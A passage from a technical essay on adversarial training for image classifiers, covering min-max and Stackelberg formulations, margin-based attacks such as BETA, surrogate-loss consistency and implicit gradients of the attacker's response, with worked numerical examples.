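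Training is noisy, so fluctuating weights alone do not prove that the two players are cycling. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) studies a game in which an eavesdropper on a quantum communication link and a detector take turns training against each other. The game had not settled after 20 rounds. The paper describes a control that retrains one player several times against an unchanged opponent. If the results vary as much as they do between rounds, the fluctuations may come from the training procedure rather than from the players responding to each other. Balcan and colleagues did not run this control, but their comparison with the nested objective partly replaces it, since both methods used the same optimizer.

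### One small step at a time

The most informative MNIST result comes from varying the number of gradient steps that the defender takes on each set of attacks. With one step, turn-taking and the nested objective gave similar robust accuracy. Turn-taking's accuracy was 10 points lower with two steps and almost 20 points lower with three, while the nested objective improved slightly.

The match at one step is what Danskin's theorem would lead one to expect, although Balcan and colleagues call it surprising. Wherever the hinge loss is positive, its derivative with respect to w_i is −yx_i + ε sign(w_i), both in the nested objective and when the attack has just been computed and is held fixed, so the two methods take the same step. In the one-feature example, the nested loss has slope 0.2 for positive weights and −0.4 for negative ones, so small steps bring the weight close to zero from either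 side.

The non-convergence result therefore shows the risk of training too long on the same attacks. It applies much less to the standard loop, which takes small steps against fresh attacks and so approximately descends the nested loss.

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives a guarantee for this kind of loop that does not require a linear model. It assumes that the loss is smooth and that every attack comes within γ of the highest possible loss. Over T steps, with a step size proportional to 1/√T, the defender then approaches points where the worst-case loss is nearly flat. The squared slope of a smoothed version of the worst-case loss falls on average in proportion to 1/√T, down to a floor proportional to γ.

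The guarantee concerns only the long run, so a single step can still raise the worst-case loss, as in the earlier near-tie. It also does not ensure that the flat point is a good one, and it assumes that the attacker always comes close to the global maximum, which nobody can verify for a deep network.

### When the order of play stops mattering

Jin and colleagues describe adversarial training as a sequential game, in which the defender commits to a model and the attacker sees it before choosing an attack. In the solution, called a Stackelberg solution, the defender picks the θ with the lowest worst-case loss and the attacker plays δ*(θ). Finding this solution is exactly the min-max problem. A Nash equilibrium applies to games in which both players choose at the same time.

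The order matters for models A and B. A defender who moves first chooses A and suffers a loss of 0.8. If the attacker had to move first, its best choice would be δ₃, the defender would answer with A, and the loss would be only 0.4. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the loss when the attacker goes first is at most the loss when the defender does:

$$\max_{\delta}\min_{\theta}\,\ell(\theta,\delta) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\max_{\delta}\,\ell(\theta,\delta)$$

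The two sides are equal when the game has a saddle point, a pair (θ*, δ*) such that, for every θ and every allowed δ,

$$\ell(\theta^*,\delta) \;\le\; \ell(\theta^*,\delta^*) \;\le\; \ell(\theta,\delta^*)$$

This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. It implies that θ* also solves the min-max problem, because the worst-case loss of θ* is ℓ(θ*, δ*), which for any θ is at most ℓ(θ, δ*), and ℓ(θ, δ*) is at most the worst-case loss of θ.

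A saddle point exists if the loss is convex in θ and concave in δ, and both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. The loss of a deep network is neither convex nor concave. Jin and colleagues give sin(θ + δ) as a simple example of a function with no saddle point. The defender wants the sine to be −1, the attacker wants it to be 1, and whichever player moves last can achieve their goal. A Stackelberg solution exists whenever the loss is continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded.

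If the game has a saddle point, the defender could in principle train only on the fixed attack δ*, but non-robust models may do just as well against δ* as the robust one. For example, the game with loss θδ has its saddle point at θ = 0 and δ = 0, and every model has zero loss when δ = 0. The game of Balcan and colleagues avoids this problem because its penalty on large weights leaves only one best classifier for any given attack. Turn-taking can also fail to reach an existing saddle point, as it does in both games.

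### Does a saddle point exist for classifiers?

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that a game much like adversarial training has no saddle point. In this game, neither player may randomize, there are two classes, and the loss is the classification error. The attacker is also penalized, either for the share of examples it moves or for the average distance it moves them.

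Because of the penalty, the attacker moves only examples close enough to the decision boundary to change class. This leaves a strip on one side of the boundary without the examples that belonged there. The defender's best response is to assign the strip to the other class. That moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "will never achieve a perfect defense". This is correct for their game if a perfect defense means a classifier that is also the best response to its own worst attack. But a defender doesn't need such a classifier. Models A and B have no saddle point either, and A is still more robust than B. Without a saddle point, the defender loses the option of training to the end on one fixed attack and stopping there.

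Balcan and colleagues could find an equilibrium because their game has no penalty for the attacker. Their attacker keeps shifting the non-robust features even after the weights on them have reached zero and the shift does no damage. If shifting carried any penalty, the attacker would stop, the features would return to their original means, and the defender would have a reason to use them again. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can exist without the penalty, but call it trivial and say that a real attacker has reasons not to make useless changes. However, the usual min-max formula has no such penalty, so on this point Balcan and colleagues' game is closer to standard adversarial training.

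*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that an equilibrium does not require linearity. With two classes, classification error as the loss and no penalty, an equilibrium exists if the defender may assign any measurable region of the input space to either class. But a developer can choose only regions that a particular network can represent, and trains with a surrogate loss. Pydi and Jog leave open whether their result extends to more classes or other losses.

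### Letting the players randomize

A player can also choose at random among several options, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose the defender uses model A for about 76% of inputs and model B for the rest, and the attacker must choose δ without knowing which model it will face. The average loss is then 0.66 under both δ₂ and δ₃, and lower under δ₁. This is better than the 0.8 the defender gets from A alone. The attacker can hold the defender to the same 0.66 by playing δ₂ about 65% of the time and δ₃ otherwise. Neither player can gain by changing its mix, so the order of play no longer matters.

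*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves this in general. If the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, and both players may randomize, the game has the same value whichever player moves first. An approximate equilibrium then exists, and an exact one exists if the set of models is closed and bounded and the loss varies suitably with the parameters. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the existence result to a slightly different version of the game.

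So there is a random attack that doesn't use the defender's model and still does as much damage, on average, as an attacker who knows the defender's mix. But finding this attack requires solving a max-min problem, in which evaluating a candidate attack means training the best classifier against it. The two problems are therefore still nested, with the roles reversed. Training against the attack may also fail to identify a robust model. On the 65% mix above, A and B have the same average loss, so a defender who trained on it would have no reason to avoid B.

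How much randomizing helps depends on which models the defender can choose from. In an example by Meunier and colleagues, class −1 sits at the point 0, class 1 is split equally between −1 and 1, and the attacker can move any point by 1. They show that choosing by coin toss between two classifiers that are each wrong on every example under attack lowers the error to 75%. But a classifier that gave every input the same label would be wrong only 50% of the time, without randomizing.

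Mixed strategies also offer a way to make use of cycles. *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) studies games in which two players take alternating gradient steps to adjust their probabilities over a finite list of options. Such steps can circle forever in a game like θδ when θ and δ are unbounded. In the finite games, however, the average of all the probabilities played so far approaches an equilibrium, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. For A and B, the defender's average would approach the 76% mix. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not produce a random choice between them, so a developer would have to keep and run several networks.

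Meunier and colleagues trained such mixtures on CIFAR-10, and each update still used a fresh ten-step PGD attack on the current mixture. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by just over one percentage point of robust accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

Pinot and colleagues report a much larger gain from a mixture of two networks, built in a way that resembles a single round of turn-taking. They trained one network adversarially, attacked it, and trained a second network on the resulting images. The mixture uses the first network 80% of the time. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55% under a PGD attack adapted to the mixture, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

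That figure looks too high. If the first network is as robust as the one in the comparison, at 42%, attacking it alone would reduce the mixture's accuracy to at most 0.8 × 42% + 20% = 53.6%, even if the second network never made a mistake. The adapted attack apparently missed perturbations that this simpler one would have found, so the real gain is probably smaller than 13 points.

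## Why give the attacker and the defender different objectives?

Taking turns separates the attacker from the defender in time, but both still work on the same loss. Robey et al. (ICLR 2024) argue that sharing a loss weakens the attack, so their attacker maximizes the negative margin while the defender still minimizes cross-entropy.

### An upper bound works for the defender but not for the attacker

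A defender who lowers an upper bound on the classification error also limits the error, but an attacker who raises the bound may cause no error at all. Cross-entropy is such a bound when computed with logarithms to base 2. With natural logarithms it is not, because a misclassified image counts as an error of 1 but its loss can be as low as ln 2, or about 0.69. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, has a similar condition in its bound for two classes, that the surrogate must be at least 1 when the classifier's score is zero. Rescaling does not change which perturbation has the largest loss, so the examples below use natural logarithms.

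Robey and colleagues illustrate the attacker's problem with two outputs that a network might produce. With ten classes and a shift of 0.01, the outputs are:

| | Probability of the right class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.11 | 0.10 | right | 2.21 |
| Output B | 0.49 | 0.51 | wrong | 0.71 |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy prefers output A, which is harmless. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right class, and in output A that probability is low because the network is unsure about all ten classes.

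Robey and colleagues add that the surrogate can be arbitrarily large while the error is zero. For cross-entropy, this is true only if the number of classes can grow. With K classes, a correct prediction gives the right class a probability of at least 1/K, so the loss is at most ln K. For ten classes, ln K is 2.30, so a loss above that means a wrong prediction. A loss below ln 2, or 0.69, means a correct one, because the right class then has a probability above one half. A loss between these two values is possible with either a correct or a wrong prediction. This uncertain range extends up to 6.91 with 1,000 classes and disappears with two, where ln K equals ln 2.

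### A cross-entropy attack that fails even when it is optimal

The table above does not prove that a cross-entropy attack would ever go wrong, since a single image might not have both outputs within reach. The second example that Robey and colleagues give closes this gap. A linear classifier takes an input of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1) and class 1 is right, so the scores are 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may add any perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) of ordinary Euclidean length up to 0.8, which changes the scores to 1 − δ₂, −δ₁ and δ₁. The cross-entropy is then

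$$\ln\!\Big(1 + \big(e^{-\delta_1}+e^{\delta_1}\big)\,e^{\delta_2-1}\Big)$$

Increasing δ₂ lowers the score of the right class. Moving δ₁ away from zero raises the score of one wrong class but lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum of the two exponentials hardly changes. The best cross-entropy attack therefore spends the whole budget on δ₂. (To check this, set δ₂ = √(0.64 − δ₁²). The logarithm of the second term inside the brackets then has slope tanh δ₁ − δ₁/δ₂, which is negative for every positive δ₁, and the problem is symmetric in δ₁.)

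A margin attacker targets one wrong class at a time. For class 3, the negative margin is δ₁ + δ₂ − 1, so the attacker splits the budget equally between the two coordinates.

| Perturbation | Score of class 1 (right) | Score of class 2 | Score of class 3 | Cross-entropy | Largest negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | −1 |
| Best for cross-entropy: (0, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.20 |
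| Best for the margin: (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

The cross-entropy attack reaches a higher loss than the margin attack, but only the margin attack fools the classifier. More PGD steps or restarts would not help the cross-entropy attack, because (0, 0.8) is already the exact maximum of the cross-entropy loss. The same happens for any budget between about 0.71 and 1.

A formula in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) makes the cause easier to see. If M_j is the score of wrong class j minus the score of the right class, the cross-entropy is

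$$L = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y} e^{M_j}\Big)$$

The loss adds up contributions from all the wrong classes, but the attacker needs only one of them to outscore the correct class. The exponential gives most of the weight to the largest margin, and more so as the scores are scaled up. If we double all three scores in the example, every prediction stays the same, but the best cross-entropy perturbation becomes roughly (0.48, 0.64), which does fool the classifier. So the success of a cross-entropy attack can depend on the scale of the scores.

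### Maximizing the margin solves the attacker's problem

Proposition 1 in the paper shows that the negative margin doesn't have this defect. For a fixed model and an image x with label y, let M_j(δ) be the negative margin for wrong class j on the image x + δ. Let j* be the wrong class and δ* the allowed perturbation that together maximize M_j(δ). The proposition states that δ* also maximizes the classification error.

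The proof has two cases:

- If the largest margin is positive, class j* outscores the right class on x + δ*. The model gets the image wrong, so the error is 1, and it cannot be higher.
- If the largest margin is zero or negative, no wrong class outscores the right class under any allowed perturbation. Counting ties as correct, the error is 0 everywhere, so every perturbation maximizes it, including δ*.

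The argument uses only the sign of the margin, so it would also work with any other function that is positive for wrong predictions and zero or negative for right ones. With three or more classes, no cross-entropy threshold separates right predictions from wrong ones, because a right prediction and a wrong one can have the same loss.

Robey and colleagues also say that the attacker should maximize a lower bound on the error, but this describes their method less accurately. The negative margin can be 5 when the error is 1, so it is not a lower bound. Being a lower bound is also not enough, since the constant 0 is one and gives an attacker no guidance.

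With two classes there is only one margin M, and the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^M), which increases with M. The same perturbation therefore maximizes both. Giving the attacker a separate objective changes the exact attack only when there are at least three classes.

### The non-zero-sum problem and BETA

Putting the two objectives together gives the bilevel problem

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*(\theta),\,y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*(\theta)\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\; M_j(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

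The game is no longer zero-sum, because the perturbation with the largest margin need not have the largest cross-entropy. To approximate the attacker's response, Robey and colleagues use an algorithm called Best Targeted Attack, or BETA:

1. For each wrong class j, start a separate perturbation δ_j.
2. For a fixed number of steps, move each δ_j in the direction that raises its own margin M_j, using a standard optimizer such as Adam or RMSprop. After each step, project δ_j back into the budget and the range of valid images.
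3. Return the perturbation with the largest margin.

The training method, BETA-AT, runs this attack on the current model before each update and then lowers the cross-entropy on the perturbed images. With ten classes, the attacker runs nine searches per image instead of one. An appendix describes a smoothed version in which the defender trains on all nine perturbations and gives more weight to those with larger margins.

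The attacker could save time by targeting only the wrong class that starts with the highest score, but Mianjy and Arora show how this can fail. In their example, three classes have the scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, the input is (1, 0), and the budget is 0.3. The scores start at 2, 1 and 0. The second class can never overtake the first, because x₁ stays positive and the second score is always half the first. But raising x₂ by 0.3 lifts the third score to 3, which fools the classifier. Maximizing cross-entropy also works in this example. The loss at that perturbation is 1.41, and with three classes any loss above ln 3 (about 1.10) means the input is misclassified, so the perturbation with the highest loss must also fool the classifier.

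Margin attacks existed before BETA. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) describes a version of PGD that maximizes Carlini and Wagner's earlier margin loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes MultiTargeted, an attack by Gowal and colleagues that divides its steps among several runs and targets a different class in each. Robey and colleagues acknowledge MultiTargeted and point to two differences from their own work. Gowal and colleagues' theory covers only linear functions, and they did not use the attack for training.

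### How well BETA finds adversarial examples

Robey and colleagues ran BETA on nine of the top CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with 30 steps and a single start. Accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, a net difference of 3 to 17 of the 10,000 test images. BETA was 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on average.

These are good results for a simple attack, but they are little evidence that BETA improves on older targeted attacks. AutoAttack already contains one, APGD-T, whose loss compares the scores of the target class and the correct class. When Robey and colleagues ran APGD-T with the same 30 steps and single start as BETA, it tied with BETA on one model and was stronger on the other eight by at most 0.13 points. They report no separate running time for APGD-T, so BETA's speed advantage over AutoAttack may come mostly from running one short attack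 instead of four long ones.

A comparison with cross-entropy PGD is more relevant to the choice of objective. The paper includes smaller networks trained with PGD, TRADES and a related method called MART. On the best checkpoint of each, ten-step BETA lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.6 points more than 40-step PGD did. For the PGD-trained network, accuracy was 45.91% under PGD and 43.64% under BETA. This fits the theory, but the comparison somewhat favors BETA, because its nine searches add up to 90 steps per image. On the last checkpoint of the PGD-trained network, BETA was the weaker attack, with an accuracy of 40.21% compared with 39.45% under 40-step PGD.

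An exact margin attack could never do worse than PGD, so BETA must have missed the maximum on some images. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes one way this can happen. The gradient of the margin has two parts, one that raises the score of the wrong class and one that lowers the score of the right class. If the two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger part and can get stuck. In the paper's toy example, a margin attack ends at a point that the model still classifies correctly. Gradient steps may miss the maximum even though Proposition 1 guarantees that it is worth finding.

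### The size of the gradient and the reflected loss

Experiments sometimes show a large gap between the two losses because the gradient of the cross-entropy is very small, which is unrelated to upper bounds. With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the margin M is 1/(1 + e^(−M)). If the network is confident and right, say with M = −10, the slope is about 0.00005, and an attacker that takes steps proportional to the gradient barely changes the perturbation. Standard PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small slope does no harm unless it rounds to zero.

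*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found this problem while re-examining a published defense. The original evaluation reported that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. Its PGD implementation left out the sign operation. The size of the cross-entropy gradient can vary by several orders of magnitude, while the size of the margin gradient usually stays within one order of magnitude.

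The same effect probably explains much of what Mianjy and Arora found with their reflected loss. They share Robey and colleagues' objection to the usual attacker. For two classes, their attacker maximizes

$$-\ln\big(1+e^{-M}\big)$$

The reflected loss is a lower bound on the classification error, but it is always negative, so the bound alone is not enough to prove that an attack has succeeded. It increases with M, so it has the same exact maximizer as cross-entropy. Reflection does change the slope, which is close to 1 when the network is confident and right. It also makes the loss concave in M, which Mianjy and Arora use to prove that PGD converges.

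The reflected loss was tested on networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones. Under FGSM and an attack that repeats small FGSM steps, both of which use only the sign of the gradient, error rates with and without reflection matched to three decimal places. Under PGD with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, reflection raised a normally trained network's error from 0.3% to 25.6%. We would expect this pattern if the gain comes from larger gradients.

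The convergence proof covers two-layer networks with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. If some perturbation fools the network by a clear margin, PGD finds one at least about half as damaging, by the proof's measure. But if the best perturbation only just fools the network, the number of steps PGD needs to find one that works can grow without limit.

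On CIFAR-10, Mianjy and Arora targeted only the leading wrong class as a shortcut. After training with 16 attack steps at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 48.79% with reflection and 48.92% without. Reflection had no significant effect at the other budgets and step counts either. In the experiment with zeros and ones, PGD without reflection was a much weaker attack but still trained fairly robust networks. Mianjy and Arora took this as a sign that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack.

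### Does cross-entropy void all guarantees?

Robey and colleagues make the stronger claim that using a surrogate in the standard zero-sum method "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". The three-class example supports this claim for the attacker, because even the exact maximum of the cross-entropy may fail to reveal an adversarial example that exists, but the claim is too strong for the defender.

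A short argument by Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, shows why, and it extends easily to more classes. If any allowed perturbation fools the model, the cross-entropy at that perturbation is at least ln 2. The largest cross-entropy within the budget must then be at least ln 2 as well, whether or not the perturbation that attains it fools the model. With logarithms to base 2, so that ln 2 becomes 1, this gives

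$$\text{worst-case error} \;\le\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{\text{margin}},\,y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

where δ_margin is an exact solution of the margin attack. The right-hand side is the objective of standard adversarial training, and the middle is the objective that Robey and colleagues propose. In the three-class example, the numbers are 1, 1.33 and 1.40.

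The zero-sum objective guarantees a limit on how often an attacker can fool the model. If the objective averages 0.3 over the data, an attacker can fool the model on at most 30% of the images. The non-zero-sum objective gives a tighter guarantee of the same kind, which is a real but modest advantage. Both guarantees assume an exact attack, and neither PGD nor BETA is certain to be exact.

### Does the lowest loss mean the lowest error?

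An upper bound is useful when the loss is small, but on hard data even the best possible model has a high loss. We then want a consistent surrogate, meaning one for which getting close to the lowest possible loss also means getting close to the lowest possible error. In ordinary two-class training, a convex surrogate is consistent exactly when its slope at zero exists and is negative, which is true of the usual choices.

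Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex surrogate is consistent for every data distribution once an attacker can alter the inputs. In the counterexample Frank describes, both classes are uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius ε, so the inputs carry no information about the label. A model that always predicts the same class has an error of 50%. A second model gives every point a score of 1/n except the centre of the ball, which gets −1/n, and predicts the class from the sign of the score. The attacker can move every point of the positive class to the centre, and the model already gets the negative class wrong, so its error is 100% for every n. Yet as n grows, all the scores approach zero and the surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value.

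The upper bound still holds, since the rescaled loss approaches 1, which is the model's error. But the loss can't be used to distinguish this model from one that is wrong half as often. Changing the decision rule would fix the example. If the model predicted the positive class only for scores above 1/n, it would always predict the negative class and be wrong 50% of the time. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) argues more generally that convex losses are not a problem if the developer chooses a suitable threshold.

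Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, identified which surrogates are consistent for all distributions. Write φ(s) for the loss when the right class has score s, and consider an input for which both labels are equally likely. The surrogate is consistent if and only if some score s makes the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) lower than φ(0), which means that committing to one class gives a lower average loss than staying undecided. No convex loss can satisfy this condition. A loss that levels off at 1 for wrong predictions can, because a very wrong prediction then has no higher loss than an undecided one.

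The choice between these kinds of loss can matter even for simple models. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the best linear classifier under a loss that levels off leaves 1.2% of instances vulnerable, compared with 10.4% for the best one under a convex hinge loss.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) partly answers how often consistency fails on realistic data. If the data distribution is smooth enough, a typical convex loss is consistent exactly when the most robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't affect the worst-case error. When the two classes are bell curves with equal variance, the loss is consistent if ε is less than half the distance between their means, and inconsistent once the attacker can make the means meet. Balcan and colleagues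 use the same condition on ε to separate robust features from non-robust ones. Nobody yet has a general rule for data with many dimensions, such as images.

Where consistency holds, Frank's 2025 paper also bounds how fast the error approaches its minimum. In one example, the inputs lie in two intervals, too far apart for the attacker to move a point from one to the other, and a quarter of the labels in each interval are wrong. For logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, Frank's formula gives an excess error of at most about 20 times the excess loss, where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. This factor grows without limit as the labels under the best attack approach an even split between the two classes.

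These failures do not support giving the attacker a different objective, because all of these results are for two classes, where the cross-entropy attacker and the margin attacker choose the same perturbations. The defender's loss is also the same, so the non-zero-sum problem has exactly the same inconsistency as the zero-sum one. In the counterexample, the inconsistency comes from the convex loss that the defender minimizes, and the method of Robey and colleagues does not change that loss.

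For more than two classes, Mao and colleagues change the defender's loss instead. They add a smooth term to losses such as cross-entropy and prove that, for the set of models the developer trains, the excess classification error under attack is small whenever the excess loss is small enough. Their bounds include correction terms for cases where that set doesn't contain an ideal model. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, the resulting training method outperformed TRADES and had higher accuracy on clean images. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) includes these results in a broader treatment of surrogate losses for problems with several classes.

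## Does a separate attack objective free the defender from the attacker's solution?

No, a defender who minimizes cross-entropy while the attacker maximizes the negative margin still needs the attacker's solution for the current θ. Unlike in the zero-sum game, gradient descent here also requires knowing how that solution changes with θ.

### The guarantee needs a current attack

Robey and colleagues omit θ from their notation for the attack when they call the attacker and defender decoupled, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the description. But in a footnote criticizing another method, Robey and colleagues write the attack as δ*(θ) and treat its dependence on θ as part of what makes a problem bilevel.

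The dependence matters for their guarantee. If δ*(θ) is an exact margin attack on model θ, and L is cross-entropy with logarithms to base 2, then

$$\text{worst-case error of }\theta \;=\; \text{error of }\theta\text{ at }\delta^*(\theta) \;\le\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*(\theta),\,y)$$

The equality is Proposition 1, and the inequality holds because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. If the attack is computed for another model θ′, the error of θ at δ*(θ′) can be lower than θ's worst-case error, so the loss there is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the attacker's success rate.

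The earlier classifier with scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ shows how misleading an attack computed before the last update can be. On the input (0, −1), where class 1 is right, its scores are 1, 0 and 0. Suppose that before the update the model gave class 1 the score 2 + x₂ and the other two classes a score of 0. Its scores on this input were the same, but the exact margin attack on it, with a budget of 0.8, is (0, −0.8). On the current model, that perturbation raises the score of the right class to 1.8, and the loss is only 0.41. If the attack had been computed on the current model, a loss below 1 would prove that no allowed perturbation fools the model. But the perturbation (0.57, 0.57) fools it, with a loss of 1.33.

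### How the attack moves with the model

Let A(θ, δ) be the attacker's objective and ℓ(θ, δ) the defender's loss on one image. The defender minimizes F(θ) = ℓ(θ, δ*(θ)), where δ*(θ) maximizes A. If δ*(θ) moves smoothly, the total gradient has the same two terms as in the zero-sum game, one for the change in the loss on the present attack and one for the attacker's reaction:

$$\nabla F(\theta) = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta,\delta^*)}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta \ell(\theta,\delta^*)}_{\text{response term}}$$

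To find the implicit gradient dδ*/dθ, start with an attack strictly inside the budget. The attacker's objective is flat there, so ∇_δ A(θ, δ*(θ)) = 0. This stays true as θ changes, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to θ must also be zero:

$$\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}A + \nabla^2_{\delta\delta}A\,\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}A\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}A$$

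The mixed derivative measures how much a change in θ alters the slope of the attacker's objective with respect to δ. The inverse of the curvature converts that change in slope into a movement of the peak, which is larger when the peak is flatter. If some pixels have reached their limit of ε and the objective still increases beyond it, those pixels do not move, and the formula applies to the remaining ones. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values and a network with 11 million parameters, dδ*/dθ has about 34 billion entries. The defender never has to write them all out because it needs only their product with ∇_δ ℓ, but even the product requires second derivatives.

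In the zero-sum game A equals ℓ, and the response term is zero, as the earlier argument for a pixel budget showed. The term is also zero under a budget on Euclidean length. If the attack lies on the surface of the ball, the gradient of the loss points straight outward, since otherwise the attacker could increase the loss by moving along the surface. A small change in θ can only move the attack along the surface, at a right angle to that gradient, so this movement doesn't change the loss to first order.

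This argument fails when A and ℓ differ. No small allowed change to the attack can then improve the attacker's objective, but the defender's loss may still change as the attack responds to the model. In the three-class example, suppose the last score changes from x₁ to ax₁, with a just above 1. As a grows, the best margin attack turns from (0.57, 0.57) towards the x₁ axis. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a has a direct term of 0.26 and a response term of −0.08, for a total of 0.17. A defender who holds the attack fixed gets the right sign but overestimates the slope by about half.

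The published BETA-AT algorithm treats the perturbation as fixed when it differentiates the cross-entropy on the perturbed image with respect to θ, even though the perturbation would change with θ. The step looks the same as in standard adversarial training, but Danskin's theorem no longer justifies it because the attacker's and defender's objectives differ.

### Exact, fresh attacks that lead to the wrong model

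A game in which each player chooses one number shows how leaving out the response term can increase the defender's loss. The attacker chooses δ between −2 and 2 to maximize θδ − δ²/2, so δ* = θ as long as θ is in the same range. The defender's loss is (θ − 1)²/2 + δ²/2.

With the attack held fixed, the gradient is θ − 1, so training stops at θ = 1. The attacker then chooses δ = 1, and the loss is 1/2. But the defender's actual problem is to minimize (θ − 1)²/2 + θ²/2, whose minimum is 1/4, at θ = 1/2. The implicit gradient is 1 and the slope of the loss in δ is δ* = θ, so the response term is θ. Adding it gives a total gradient of 2θ − 1, which is zero at θ = 1/2.

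Suppose that two defenders start at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.5, and both receive an exact new attack before every update:

| Updates made | θ, attack held fixed | Loss | θ, total gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Many | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A defender who holds the attack fixed reaches the best model after one update, then moves away from it and ends with the same loss as at the start. Smaller steps would not help, and neither would a stronger attack, because the attack is already exact.

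The two stopping points solve different games. The point θ = 1 and δ = 1 is a Nash equilibrium, whereas θ = 1/2 is the Stackelberg solution, in which the defender commits first. Robey and colleagues pose the Stackelberg problem, but the BETA-AT update searches for a point where the defender gains nothing by moving while the attack stays fixed.

How much this matters for image classifiers is an open question. With a pixel budget, strong attacks tend to push many pixels to their limits, where the implicit gradient is zero. In a linear classifier, every pixel with a non-zero effect reaches its limit, so the response term is zero for any small change in θ. Deep networks are not linear, so some of the response term probably remains.

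The response term is also nonzero in a zero-sum game if the attacker stops early. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021) treats the attack as the result of K update steps and differentiates through all of them, which is called unrolling. It splits the gradient into a "leader" part, which corresponds to the direct term, and a "leader-follower interaction", and notes that standard adversarial training uses only the leader part. In the earlier zero-sum game with loss θδ − δ²/2, suppose θ = 0.5 and the attacker takes one gradient step from zero with step size 0.4, reaching δ = 0.2. The direct term is 0.2 and the response term is 0.12. Their sum, 0.32, is closer than the direct term alone to the true slope of the worst-case loss, 0.5.

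This is not always an improvement. The sum is the exact gradient of the loss under a one-step attack, and a defender can lower that loss either by becoming more robust or by misleading the attacker's search. A method that uses the response of an approximate attack therefore needs testing against attacks that work differently.

### Fast-BAT

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, built a training method around the response term. They started from Fast-AT (Wong and colleagues, 2020), which saves time by attacking each image with a single signed gradient step from a random starting point. In slides on the work, they use "decouple" to mean giving the attack its own objective. On the next slide they call the implicit gradient the "fingerprint" of a bilevel problem, so they clearly do not mean that the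 defender can ignore the attacker's solution.

Their attacker has a problem simple enough to solve with a formula. Let z be a starting perturbation and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation at z. When the attack starts from the same loss that the defender uses, the attacker maximizes

$$g^\top(\delta - z) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta - z\|^2$$

This is a straight-line approximation of the loss, minus a penalty for moving far from z. The only solution is

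$$\delta^*(\theta) = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(z + g/\lambda\big)$$

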